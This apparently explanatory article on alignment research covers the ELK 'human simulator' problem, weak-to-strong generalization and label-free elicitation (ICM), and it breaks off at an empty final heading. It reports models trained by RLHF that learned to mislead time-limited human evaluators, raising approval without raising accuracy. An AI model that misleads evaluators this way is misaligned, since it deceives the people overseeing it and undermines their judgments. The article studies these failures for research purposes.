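# Training without human labels that outperforms human labels: is it evidence against human simulation?

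## What is human simulation, and why might human labels teach it?

Human simulation is a possible failure in AI training, in which a model answers questions with what a person would believe, mistakes included, even when information inside the model supports a different answer. Language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, might learn to do this because their training relies heavily on human judgment. People write sample answers, mark answers right or wrong, or choose the better of two, and training pushes the model towards answers like the ones they favoured. This works when people can recognise a good answer, but on questions too hard for them to judge, the model may also learn to match human error.

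One response is to train without human judgments. In 2025 researchers reported that models trained on their own labels did better than models trained on labels from human annotators. This might be evidence that a model can give true answers where people would give false ones. To judge whether it is, we first need to define some terms and then describe more exactly what simulating a human would involve.

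### How developers train a language model

Developers start from a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Given the first half of a recipe, a base model writes the second half. Predicting text well across many kinds of documents requires a lot of information about subjects such as mathematics, medicine and manners, but a base model does not reliably use that information when someone asks it a question.

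Two common ways to get the model to do a task are prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting changes only the input. In zero-shot prompting, the user asks the question without any examples, and in few-shot prompting, the user puts some labelled examples before the question. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the task, which changes the model itself.

A label is the answer that goes with an example, such as "true" for a claim or "response A" for a pair of chatbot responses. Human labels come from individual annotators, who may be wrong or inconsistent. Gold labels are a benchmark's reference answers, which researchers treat as correct when they measure accuracy. The difference can be smaller than it sounds. For Alpaca, a dataset of paired chatbot responses, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) uses one annotator's choice as the human label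 and the majority vote of four people as the gold label, so the gold label is still a human opinion, though a steadier one.

Developers usually use labels on pairs of responses to train a reward model, which scores answers by predicting which ones people prefer. They then train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to give answers that earn high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If annotators make a mistake often enough, the chatbot can learn it through the reward model, even if no annotator ever sees the chatbot's answers.

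### When people cannot judge the answer

Some judgments are easy to make but hard to spell out, like whether a photograph contains a bus, while others are hard to make at all. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) use the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for work that has no clear criteria of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. An AI system trained on those physicists' verdicts would have learned to affirm the aether. They argue that human approval does not guarantee correctness on such tasks, so more human feedback of the same sort does not help.

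In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of optimising for approval by applying RLHF to small language models, of about seven billion parameters, on two tasks: answering questions about long passages and writing programs. Paid evaluators judged the answers under time limits of three minutes per question and ten per program. After RLHF, they approved the models' answers more often, by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points on the questions and 14.3 on the programs, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. The evaluators also accepted more of the wrong answers, with the share rising from 41.0% to 65.1% in one of the question-answering setups.

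The time limits matter, since experts with more time would presumably have caught more errors. Learning to persuade people is also different from learning to answer as they would, though the two are related. The experiment does show that training on human judgment can raise approval without improving accuracy.

### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, gives the standard picture of human simulation. It describes an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. The vault has so many sensors and moving parts that no person can operate it, so an AI system does. One component, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage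 looks good to people.

Footage can look good even when the diamond has been stolen. A thief might swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of it in front of the camera. Human judges, who see only the screen, would give high marks to a sequence of actions that allows this. But the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its internal calculations, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. The problem is how to get the information people need out of the predictor.

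The obvious approach is to add a second component, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter. It reads the predictor's internal state and answers plain-language questions, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter on simple cases, where they are confident about what happened, and hope it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

Two very different reporters could come out of that training. A direct translator answers with what the predictor's internal picture of the world implies. If the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and converts it into a human category, such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag". A human simulator ignores most of that internal picture. It takes the predicted footage and the sequence of actions, works out what a person would conclude from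 them, and gives that as its answer. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a later write-up of proposed solutions, puts the two side by side in a pair of worlds with identical footage:

| What the camera shows | What has happened | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond on pedestal | Diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond on pedestal | Thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond | Yes | No |

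Only the second row separates them, and it is exactly the kind of case that people cannot label.

### Why labels do not favour the translator

Suppose people judge every case in the training set correctly, and the predictor also represents those cases accurately. The direct translator then gives the right answer for every case. So does the human simulator, because what a person would believe about these cases is true. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. Both reporters have the same loss, so the training data can't distinguish them.

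Training then produces whichever of the two is easier to reach, and that may well be the simulator. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. In their version, the predictor tracks individual cells, whereas people see only the number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of moving objects. A direct translator has to store each object's exact pattern of cells, which takes storage proportional to the object's size. A simulator has to store only people's rules of thumb for how objects behave, and the storage for these grows more slowly. For large enough objects, the simulator can therefore be the simpler of the two. Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for worst cases, so the example shows that training could favour the simulator but not how often it would.

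Mistakes in the labels further favour the simulator over the direct translator. Let $h(x)$ be the label a person gives to question $x$ and $t(x)$ the translator's answer, and let the loss be the share of questions on which a reporter disagrees with the label. An ideal simulator outputs $h(x)$ by definition, including any mistakes, so its loss is always zero. The translator's loss is the share of questions on which $h(x) \neq t(x)$. If people mislabel 1% of the cases and the translator is always right, its loss is 0.01, so training penalises it for answering those cases correctly.

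This holds for mistakes that follow a pattern. The simulator cannot copy random slips, because nothing about the question predicts them. In their appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues accordingly discuss systematic error, and they say that in some sense the method requires that there be none. The tolerable error rate depends on how strongly training favours the translator to begin with. If 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would do. They suggest ways to reduce errors, such as penalising an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong, or having a second AI system point out possible mistakes by the person. They regard bad labels as the lesser problem, since training can produce the simulator even when the labels are perfect.

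A better-informed labeller isn't enough either. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then labels the cases truthfully. A reporter that simulates the observer now gets some of them wrong. But a reporter that simulates a more careful human, one who checks for every trick the operator could have thought of, gets them right. It fails only later, when the AI system finds a trick that no human would have understood.

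### Weak-to-strong generalization

All of this was an argument on paper. Two years later Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI, found a way to run a related experiment, with a small model in the role of the fallible human. They fine-tuned the small model on gold labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger base model, the student, on those weak labels. For comparison they also fine-tuned the large model on gold labels, which gives a ceiling. Their measure was the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student recovers:

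$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. A perfect imitator of the supervisor would recover none of it.

The students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 language benchmarks, a GPT-4-level model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. Adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. But on chess puzzles, students with the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap, and when predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth of it.

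A student model that outperforms the source of its labels has not necessarily learned the truth. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which means the students had copied some of the errors. Larger students copied fewer. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) brings together several reasons theorists have offered for why a student might avoid some of its teacher's errors: it may have more capacity than its teacher, its training may constrain it more tightly, or training may stop before it has absorbed the teacher's mistakes. In the mathematical treatment in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), how well a supervisor teaches depends on which of its errors the student learns, so the supervisor's accuracy alone is not enough to determine it. A student might therefore lose its supervisor's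 scattered errors, keep the consistent misconceptions, and still score higher than the supervisor. It would then have a less noisy model of the supervisor, but its score would look much like that of a student that had started to track the truth.

Burns and colleagues also give a reason to expect the real problem to be harder than their experiment. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which makes it good at predicting what people will say, but it gets no comparable practice at predicting the errors of a small neural network. Imitating a human supervisor may therefore be much easier for a model than imitating a weak model was in these experiments.

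Since then, progress has been quick on the benchmark and slower outside it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap on a set of chatbot preferences. A team of AI agents worked on the same problem for five days and recovered 0.97 of it, but the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which gave them steady feedback from the gold labels. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a production-scale model, they found no gain distinguishable from noise.

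In label-free elicitation, the developer gives the model no external labels, human or machine-made, and tries to get it to use an ability it already has. The 2025 result came from a method of this kind, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), in which a base model labels the examples itself. Because the model had no annotator to copy, the result seems to support the argument that a simulator of humans should inherit their errors, and that a model that beats human labels is therefore not a human simulator.

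## How can a language model be trained on labels it wrote itself?

ICM uses a base model and a simple rule about contradictions to label a set of unlabelled examples. The developer then fine-tunes the same base model on those labels, as if annotators had written them. The hard part is getting labels good enough to train on without being given any correct answers.

The method works on questions with a few fixed answers. In the paper that introduced ICM, Wen and colleagues rewrote each task as a set of claims to mark true or false. For GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, a claim is a candidate solution. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it is a possible answer. For Alpaca, it is a statement that one chatbot response is more helpful and harmless than another. Each prompt ends with "I think this Claim is", and the base model assigns probabilities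 to "True" and "False", which the rest of the method uses.

### Scoring a set of labels

Suppose someone has correctly marked a hundred maths solutions true or false. A model that can partly check the maths should be able to guess a hidden mark from the other ninety-nine, because they show what the marks mean. If the marks are random, the other ninety-nine don't help, and the model should be right about half the time. ICM uses how well the marks predict one another as a stand-in for accuracy.

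The measure is called mutual predictability. Take a dataset $D$ of $N$ examples, where $x_i$ is a claim and $y_i$ is its label. Remove one label, put the other $N-1$ labelled examples in the prompt, and read off the probability that the base model gives to the removed label. Do this for every label and add up the logarithms:

$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big)$$

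$P_\theta$ stands for the base model's probabilities. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a perfectly predictable set of labels scores zero, and each label the model is unsure about lowers the total.

Mutual predictability is close to the probability of the whole set of labels, but it isn't the same. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, set the two side by side. To get the probability of the whole set, the model predicts the labels one after another, each from only the labels before it:

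$$\log P_\theta(\text{all labels}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; (x_1,y_1), \dots, (x_{i-1},y_{i-1})\big)$$

As an extreme case, suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to the right labelling of a dataset and 0.1 to its exact opposite. Under either labelling, each label follows with certainty from the others, so both have a mutual predictability of zero, the best possible value, even though the right one is nine times as probable. Real base models are never this certain, so the initial plausibility of the labels still has some effect on the score. But that effect shrinks as more labels are added to the prompt, and the score depends more on how well the labels fit one another.

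Predicting every label from all the others also has a practical drawback, which Qiu and colleagues give as the reason ICM only works where there are a few possible answers, such as true or false, and not on open-ended writing.

Mutual predictability on its own has an obvious loophole. If every example in a prompt carries the label "True", a base model will tend to predict "True" for the next one, whatever it contains. Labelling everything true can therefore score very well. Wen and colleagues try to close the loophole with logical consistency, a rule about which labels can go together. Two solutions to the same maths problem can't both be true if their final answers differ. "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true either. Let $c_{ij}$ equal 1 when the labels on examples $i$ and $j$ break the rule and 0 otherwise. The inconsistency count adds this up over all pairs:

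$$\mathcal{I}(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\sum_{j \neq i} c_{ij}$$

As worded, the rule for comparisons still allows both claims to be false, so labeling every claim false would satisfy it. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues later tried to find out how ICM works in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. They mark exactly one claim in each pair true, which rules out "all false" as well.

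The overall score combines the two terms:

$$U(D) = \alpha \cdot \mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues always started with $\alpha = 50$ and sometimes lowered it to 30 or 20 when the search was too slow. They decided this by watching the search run on the training data, without checking accuracy against any labels.

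### Four claims about harmlessness

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims about harmlessness, and a version of that example with made-up details shows how the two terms interact. One user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest and another asks how to fall asleep. Each question has a safe response, A, and a dangerous one, B. That gives four claims:

1. On the wasps, A is more harmless than B.
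2. On the wasps, B is more harmless than A.
3. On sleep, A is more harmless than B.
4. On sleep, B is more harmless than A.

The correct labels are true, false, true, false. They follow one idea throughout, so suppose the model gives each of them a probability of 0.9 once it has seen the other three. Now reverse the labels on the sleep question. Neither pair contradicts itself, but the labels no longer follow any single idea, and the model's probability for each falls to 0.5. Finally, label everything true. Repetition makes each label very easy to predict, say at 0.95. With $\alpha = 50$, the scores are:

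| Labelling | Probability of each label | $50 \cdot \mathcal{P}_\theta(D)$ | Contradictions | $U(D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 50 · 4 · ln 0.90 = −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| Sleep question reversed | 0.50 | 50 · 4 · ln 0.50 = −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |
| All true | 0.95 | 50 · 4 · ln 0.95 = −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

There are four contradictions in the last row because the double sum counts each of the two contradictory pairs twice.

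Mutual predictability makes the reversed labelling score far below the correct one. But "all true" scores highest, because the penalty for its contradictions is too small to cancel what repetition adds. With these probabilities, "all true" beats the correct labels whenever $\alpha$ is above about 18.5, which includes all three values that Wen and colleagues used. A larger dataset wouldn't help, since each extra pair adds the same gain from repetition and the same penalty for contradictions.

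These probabilities are invented, but Wen and colleagues report the same problem in practice. Maximising the score alone left many contradictions among the labels, so their search includes a separate step that looks for contradictions and tries to repair them.

### The search

There are too many possible labellings to find the best one exactly. A dataset of 2,560 true-or-false claims, the size of the training sets that Wen and colleagues used for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, has $2^{2560}$ of them. ICM instead builds up a labelled set gradually, using a method based on simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a change for the worse to avoid getting stuck, but does so less often as it goes on.

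The search begins by giving random labels to a few examples, typically eight, which is enough to show the model what the task looks like without adding too much noise. With no examples, the model has little idea what the task is and does barely better than guessing. When Wen and colleagues instead began with a label on every example, either random or taken from zero-shot prompting, the search often got stuck close to those initial labels.

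Each step then picks an example to label. It can be new or already labelled, so the search can correct earlier mistakes. New examples that are logically tied to labelled ones, such as the reverse of a comparison already in the set, are much more likely to be picked. Wen and colleagues suggest making them about a hundred times as likely. This lets the consistency rule take effect early in the search.

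Next, the base model labels the chosen example. The prompt contains all the other labelled examples, and the new label is "True" or "False", whichever the model gives the higher probability.

The repair step comes next. If the new label contradicts an existing one, the algorithm tries the combinations of labels for the two examples that don't contradict each other and picks the one with the highest overall score, even if labelling both true would score higher. Wen and colleagues put the repair before the decision to accept or reject. This order helps when several existing labels are wrong in the same way and the new label is right. A search that only checked whether the new label fits would reject it. Repairing first gives the algorithm a chance to correct the old labels instead.

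A repair can still fail, because the published pseudocode replaces the old pair of labels only if the new pair raises the total score, and the harmlessness example shows that it may not. Repair probably works best early on, before one label dominates the prompt.

Finally, the algorithm compares the score after the change with the score before it. Call the difference $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is positive, the change stays. If it is negative, the change stays with probability

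$$e^{\Delta / T}, \qquad T = \max\left(T_{\min},\; \frac{T_0}{1 + \beta \log n}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of steps so far and $T$ is the "temperature". Wen and colleagues set $T_0 = 10$, $T_{\min} = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.99$. With natural logarithms, the temperature is 10 at the first step, about 3.0 at the tenth, 1.8 at the hundredth and 1.3 at the thousandth. A change that lowers the score by 5 has about a 19% chance of surviving at the tenth step and a 2% chance at the thousandth. The floor of 0.01 never comes into play on datasets of a few thousand examples.

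Under this rule, adding a label usually lowers the total score, because every label adds a negative term. The exception is a label that makes the others easier to predict by enough to offset its own term. The less sure the model is of a label, the more that label lowers the score. With $\alpha = 50$, a label at probability 0.99 lowers it by 0.5 points and a label at 0.9 lowers it by 5.3. At the hundredth step, if the other labels' probabilities don't change, the search has about a 76% chance of accepting the first label and about a 5% chance of accepting the second. Lowering $\alpha$ to 20 raises the second figure to about 31%. This fits with Wen and colleagues' statement that large values of $\alpha$ usually give better labels but make the search reject too many of them. It also fits a hypothesis from Shrivastava and colleagues that the rejection rule leads the model to label easy questions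 first and use them as examples for harder ones.

The search is slow because each step recomputes the mutual predictability of the whole set, which means running the model once for every label so far. Wen and colleagues found that labelling an example took an average of 2.0 steps on Alpaca, 2.5 on TruthfulQA and 3.9 on GSM8K, measured over 128 examples. The total number of runs therefore grows with the square of the dataset's size. Labelling 256 examples takes at least about 33,000 runs, and ten times as many examples would take a hundred times as many. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model on four high-end graphics processors.

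Because the search depends on chance, two runs can end with different labels. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, therefore run it from several random starting points and keep the labelling with the highest score. This requires no outside labels, but it depends on how well the score measures label quality. Bad starting labels seem to do limited damage, at least on one benchmark. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong on TruthfulQA, using an eight-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell only moderately. They credit this to the search's ability to go back and relabel examples.

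### Longer texts

Prompting with every labelled example at once works only when the examples are short. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary on Anthropic's research blog, Wen, Ankner and colleagues listed this as one of the method's two main limitations. A single example used to train a commercial chatbot can be thousands of tokens (word fragments) long, so a few dozen might fill the whole prompt.

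A later version of the method replaces prompting with fine-tuning, so the model trains on the other examples instead of seeing them in its prompt. Done exactly, this would require a separate fine-tuned model for every label, each trained on all the others. Wen and colleagues avoid this by dividing the data into groups called folds. For each fold, they fine-tune a copy of the model on everything outside it and use that copy to relabel everything inside it. With 1,000 examples and 10 folds, that means 10 fine-tuned models per round instead of 1,000. They always put logically related examples in the same fold, so no copy trains on the reverse of a claim it is about to label.

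The rest of the procedure is simpler than the original, with no temperature and no accepting or rejecting of single labels. The base model first labels the whole dataset zero-shot, and then the rounds of relabelling begin. To repair contradictions, the algorithm finds the label the model is most confident about in each group of connected claims and changes the others to agree with it. At the end of each round, the model trains on the complete set of new labels, and the next round starts from the newly trained model.

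This makes the method practical for large datasets, but only the first round follows the original idea that each label should come from a model that hasn't trained on it. From the second round on, the starting model has already trained on every fold's earlier labels, including those for the examples it is about to relabel, so a mistake that survives the first round might be harder to correct.

### What people still supply

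No annotator marks any example in ICM, but people still affect the labels in other ways.

Most directly, someone has to write the task. In the harmlessness example, the table leaves out a fourth labelling (false, true, false, true). It contains no contradictions and follows a single idea, as the correct one does, but it treats "more harmless" as if it meant "more harmful". Both labellings satisfy the consistency rule equally well. If the correct one scores higher, it is because the base model has learned what "harmless" usually means, and the word in the prompt pushes its predictions in that direction. In the discussion under a forum post by Wen and colleagues, one person who was replicating the work described such "semantic anchors", including "truthfulness" and "helpfulness", as a large factor in the results, along with consistency.

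Mahbub and colleagues changed what ICM's labels were about by changing the prompt. They named a group in it, such as a country or an American political party, and had the model label survey answers as that group would give them. They then used those labels as few-shot examples for new questions. On GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey questions from many countries, the model predicted the most common answer in the named country 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples used the real survey answers. On a similar set of American questions divided by party, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. The same search for coherent labels thus works for "what people in this country think", and nothing in the objective is specific to "what is true".

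People also write the consistency rule, and in one case the rule gave the model information about the gold labels that it shouldn't have had. According to Wen and colleagues' blog summary, the rule for TruthfulQA was that two different answers to a question can't both be correct. But Shrivastava and colleagues found that the rule used in the experiments came from the gold labels. Two answers to the same question had to get the same label if their gold labels matched, and opposite labels if they didn't. For example, one question is about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government. The answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all have the same gold label, so the model had to label all four true or all four false. If it confidently labeled one of them false, it had to label the other three false too.

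This weakens the TruthfulQA results as evidence about label-free training, because the training used part of the answer key. The rules for the other benchmarks don't have this problem. The GSM8K rule only requires comparing the final numbers in two solutions, and the Alpaca rule only requires recognizing that two claims are opposites.

The last human contribution is the text that the base model learned from. According to Qiu and colleagues, a method that appears to have no supervision gets it from the pretrained model. ICM has less to draw on where that text covers a subject sparsely. Mahbub and colleagues found that, compared with simply asking the model, their method did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria or Russia and made those for Brazil worse. They suggest that groups with little or unrepresentative coverage in the training data benefit least.

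Wen and colleagues give people a role in training with ICM. They suggest combining it with constitutional AI, a method in which developers write down principles for a chatbot to follow. ICM would label which of two responses better follows a given principle, and a reward model would train on those labels. People would still have to check that the model had understood the principle as intended.

### The poem test

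Wen and colleagues also built a task that they expected ICM to fail. They imagined someone who happens to love poems about the sun, and used the chatbot Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the word "sun". That poem always counted as the better one. They told the 70-billion-parameter base model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than random guessing.

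The reason is salience, or how readily a model picks up a feature of the data as the thing being labelled. Someone's private fondness for the sun is unrelated to what "better" usually means when people write about poetry, so nothing in the prompt or the training text indicates it. Wen and colleagues chose the task because the answer was impossible to know, so the failure is no surprise, but it helps show what the method can find.

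A person could follow the rule "prefer the poem with the sun in it" without contradiction, and a base model that saw enough poems labelled that way could probably learn to predict the rest. Those labels might well score highly on $U(D)$ if the search reached them. But the search started from a few random labels and the word "better", and nothing in these led it there. A high score shows that a set of labels is coherent, but which of the many coherent sets the search finds depends on what the model already associates with the words in the prompt. When the word is "true", those associations come from text in which people have used it both for facts and for things they wrongly believed.

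## Where did training without labels match or beat human labels?

ICM could not recover the preference for sun poems, but Wen and colleagues' main experiments tested qualities that people often write about, such as correctness and helpfulness. Some of these experiments compared ICM's labels with gold labels, and others compared them with labels from human annotators. Matching gold labels is a good result, but only the comparison with annotators can show that ICM does better than people.

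### Three benchmarks

In each experiment, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a Llama 3.1 base model, an open model from Meta, on ICM's labels and another copy of the same model on labels from the benchmark or from annotators. They then measured how often each copy agreed with the reference answers on new examples, averaging over three runs.

| Task | Base model | Training examples | Test examples | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy with comparison labels |
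|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 billion parameters | 2,560 | 2,971 | 77.0% | 78.1% (gold) |
| TruthfulQA | 70 billion parameters | 2,560 | 1,000 | 90.9% | 92.0% (gold) |
| Alpaca | 70 billion parameters | 2,048 | 933 | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) |

In one candidate solution to a GSM8K problem, a boy who shared 40 pencils and had 10 others must have started with 50, so each of his ten boxes held five. Language models wrote the candidates, and a candidate needed more than the right final answer to count as correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also checked its steps against the benchmark's worked solution, so part of the answer key is another language model's judgment.

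A claim in TruthfulQA might be that San Francisco and Los Angeles get less rain than Boston, and the benchmark's own list of answers determines whether it is true. ICM came within 1.1 percentage points of gold labels on both GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a gap of at most about 33 GSM8K test solutions and 11 TruthfulQA answers. The TruthfulQA result is less convincing because the consistency rule revealed some of the correct answers. With the smaller Llama model, ICM also fell moderately short of gold labels on TruthfulQA.

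The gold labels that ICM matched numbered only a few thousand. GSM8K and Alpaca both have more than ten times as many labelled examples as Wen and colleagues used, and Shrivastava and colleagues found that training on all of them raised accuracy by about ten points. They didn't test ICM at that size.

The Alpaca experiment is the only one of the three that compares ICM with human annotators. ICM's lead of 2.5 points is about 23 of the 933 test comparisons. Scores varied by 0.6 to 0.7 points across the three runs, but that range doesn't include the effect of which comparisons happened to be in the test. For a score near 68% on 933 examples, that effect is typically about 1.5 points, though some of it cancels out when two models are tested on the same examples. The lead is probably real but small. Because the reference answer is a majority vote of four people, a model could gain an advantage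 by predicting the usual opinion more consistently than any one annotator expresses it.

The improvement over the base model was much larger. The base models scored about 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca with zero-shot prompting, even though Wen and colleagues used a prompt that Anthropic had refined to make base models act as assistants. ICM also beat Meta's chat versions of Llama by a wide margin. Those chat models had received a lot of human feedback, but Wen and colleagues say in their blog summary that, as far as they know, Meta hadn't trained them directly on these tasks.

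Wen and colleagues were initially very sceptical of their results, which were suspiciously close to those from training on the gold labels. They reran the experiment on different datasets and copied the data into a new file without the labels. One co-author also repeated the work on the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model using separate code. These checks make a simple mix-up unlikely, but they might not catch gold labels that got in through the consistency rule.

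### Labels from GPT-4o

For a developer without human labels, asking an existing chatbot for labels is easier than using ICM. Wen and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. On Alpaca, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 65.2%, about the same as with human labels and 2.8 points below ICM. In guessing an author's gender, GPT-4o's labels gave 77.0%, compared with 79.7% for ICM.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on human feedback, so its labels indirectly reflect human judgment. The scores alone don't show why Llama learned less from them. GPT-4o's labels may have been less accurate than Llama's own, or harder for Llama to learn from.

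### Guessing an author's gender

The gender task gives the clearest case of a model outperforming people, because its reference answers are bloggers' self-reported genders rather than anyone's opinion. Each example pairs a post by a man with a post by a woman, both from the Blog Authorship Corpus, and the task is to pick the one more likely to be the man's. The consistency rule is the same as for Alpaca. Wen and colleagues say they chose the task because base models were already much better at it than people, not because they wanted to improve gender prediction.

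The human baseline came from five annotators hired through the freelance site Upwork, all native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience. All five labelled the same 48 training examples and 100 test examples. The training labels were put in a prompt to test how well a model would do with human examples to follow, and the test labels were used to estimate how well people do the task.

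The annotators never contradicted themselves, but they were right only 53.8% of the time on the training examples and 60% on the test examples. The model reached 80.5% accuracy with gold labels and 79.7% with ICM. Prompting it with the human labels unsurprisingly did much worse, since those labels were close to chance.

The 60% baseline comes from only 100 examples, so it could easily be off by several points. It also seems to be the accuracy of individual annotators, not of their majority vote. Five annotators and 48 examples make 240 labels, and 129 correct labels out of 240 is 53.8%, a figure that no number of correct majority votes out of 48 gives. If each annotator is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority of five is right about 68% of the time. Annotators probably share some wrong ideas about how men and women write, so the gain from voting would be smaller.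 Neither sampling error nor majority voting would bring the baseline close to 80%.

It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from ICM. Wen and colleagues reported zero-shot accuracy of about 65%, but Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% on the same task, and about 78% with gold labels in the prompt. Shrivastava and colleagues aren't sure why the figures differ, but prompt format might be part of the reason. They also failed to reproduce ICM's own score. If their zero-shot figure is right, the base model was far better than the annotators before ICM searched for labels, and ICM could have added only a few points.

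### Reward models and assistants

The benchmarks test narrow judgments. Wen and colleagues also tested whether ICM could help build a whole chatbot, by using it to train a reward model and then using the reward model to train the chatbot. They published two versions of this experiment, with different results.

In the first version, Wen and colleagues took nearly 400,000 comparisons, some up to 64,000 tokens long, from the preference data that Anthropic had used to train the released Claude 3.5 Haiku. The labelling model was Claude 3 Haiku, and its only guidance about the task was the question of which response was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". They used ICM to label 6,000 of the comparisons, trained an initial reward model on those, had it label the rest, and then trained the final reward model on the full set. About 98.5% of the labels therefore came from ICM only indirectly.

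Wen and colleagues tested their label-free reward model on RewardBench, a public benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the better response higher, so guessing would get 50% right. The label-free model beat one trained on Anthropic's production human labels. The researchers then trained two assistants from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model, one with each reward model. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of the head-to-head comparisons.

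Another reward model, the one Anthropic used in producing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged those comparisons. The 60% is the share in which it scored the label-free assistant higher, and people might have chosen differently. The experiment's training data was private, which is an advantage. GSM8K or TruthfulQA could have been in a base model's pretraining text, but Wen and colleagues are certain that the production data wasn't in the pretraining text of Claude 4 Sonnet, which they used in the revised version.

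The revision has a more modest result. Wen and colleagues trained two assistants on 250,000 episodes each, where an episode is one scored attempt at a task. This time, the production reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored the assistants' responses to the RewardBench prompts. On average, the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant trained without labels matched the one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's human labels are better on mathematics and code, where answers are more clearly right or wrong.

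The label-free assistant also learned about 2.5 times as fast on the two sets of chat prompts. That would save computing time, but a reward signal that is easy to learn from isn't necessarily more accurate.

The revised paper also varied the strength of the model and the amount of data used for the reward models. The average RewardBench accuracy of the label-free ones was:

| Base model | 512 unlabelled comparisons | 5,000 unlabelled comparisons |
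|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Using the stronger model helped more than using ten times as much data. How ICM compares with human labels depends on how many human labels there are. ICM's reward model, trained on 5,000 comparisons without human labels, beat one trained on 512 human labels by 15.2% with Haiku and 6% with Sonnet. This comparison matters when human labels are too expensive to collect in bulk, but ICM had about ten times as many examples.

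With 5,000 examples each, ICM did slightly better than human labels with Claude 3.5 Haiku but worse with Claude 4 Sonnet. Much of the difference came from two hard parts of RewardBench, one on chat and one on mathematics. Most of the reward models did little better than guessing on these, but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels scored 0.66. It seems to have learned something from the human labels that ICM couldn't bring out of the base model.

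Wen and colleagues don't find this surprising, since a label-free method can't go beyond what the base model can already do. They still expect ICM to outperform human labels once models are far better than people at the task. They may be right, and the gender task is a small example. But between Haiku and Sonnet the advantage shifted towards human labels, though two models are too few to establish a trend. The quality of the human labels also matters, and these production labels were presumably better than the single annotations in Alpaca, where ICM did better.

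Accuracy on a reward benchmark is also an imperfect guide to a reward model's usefulness. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained a reward model for image descriptions without human preference labels. When they retrained it on mistakes made by the model it was meant to improve, it became better at reducing invented objects in captions, but its scores fell on every reward benchmark they used.

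### Moral judgments

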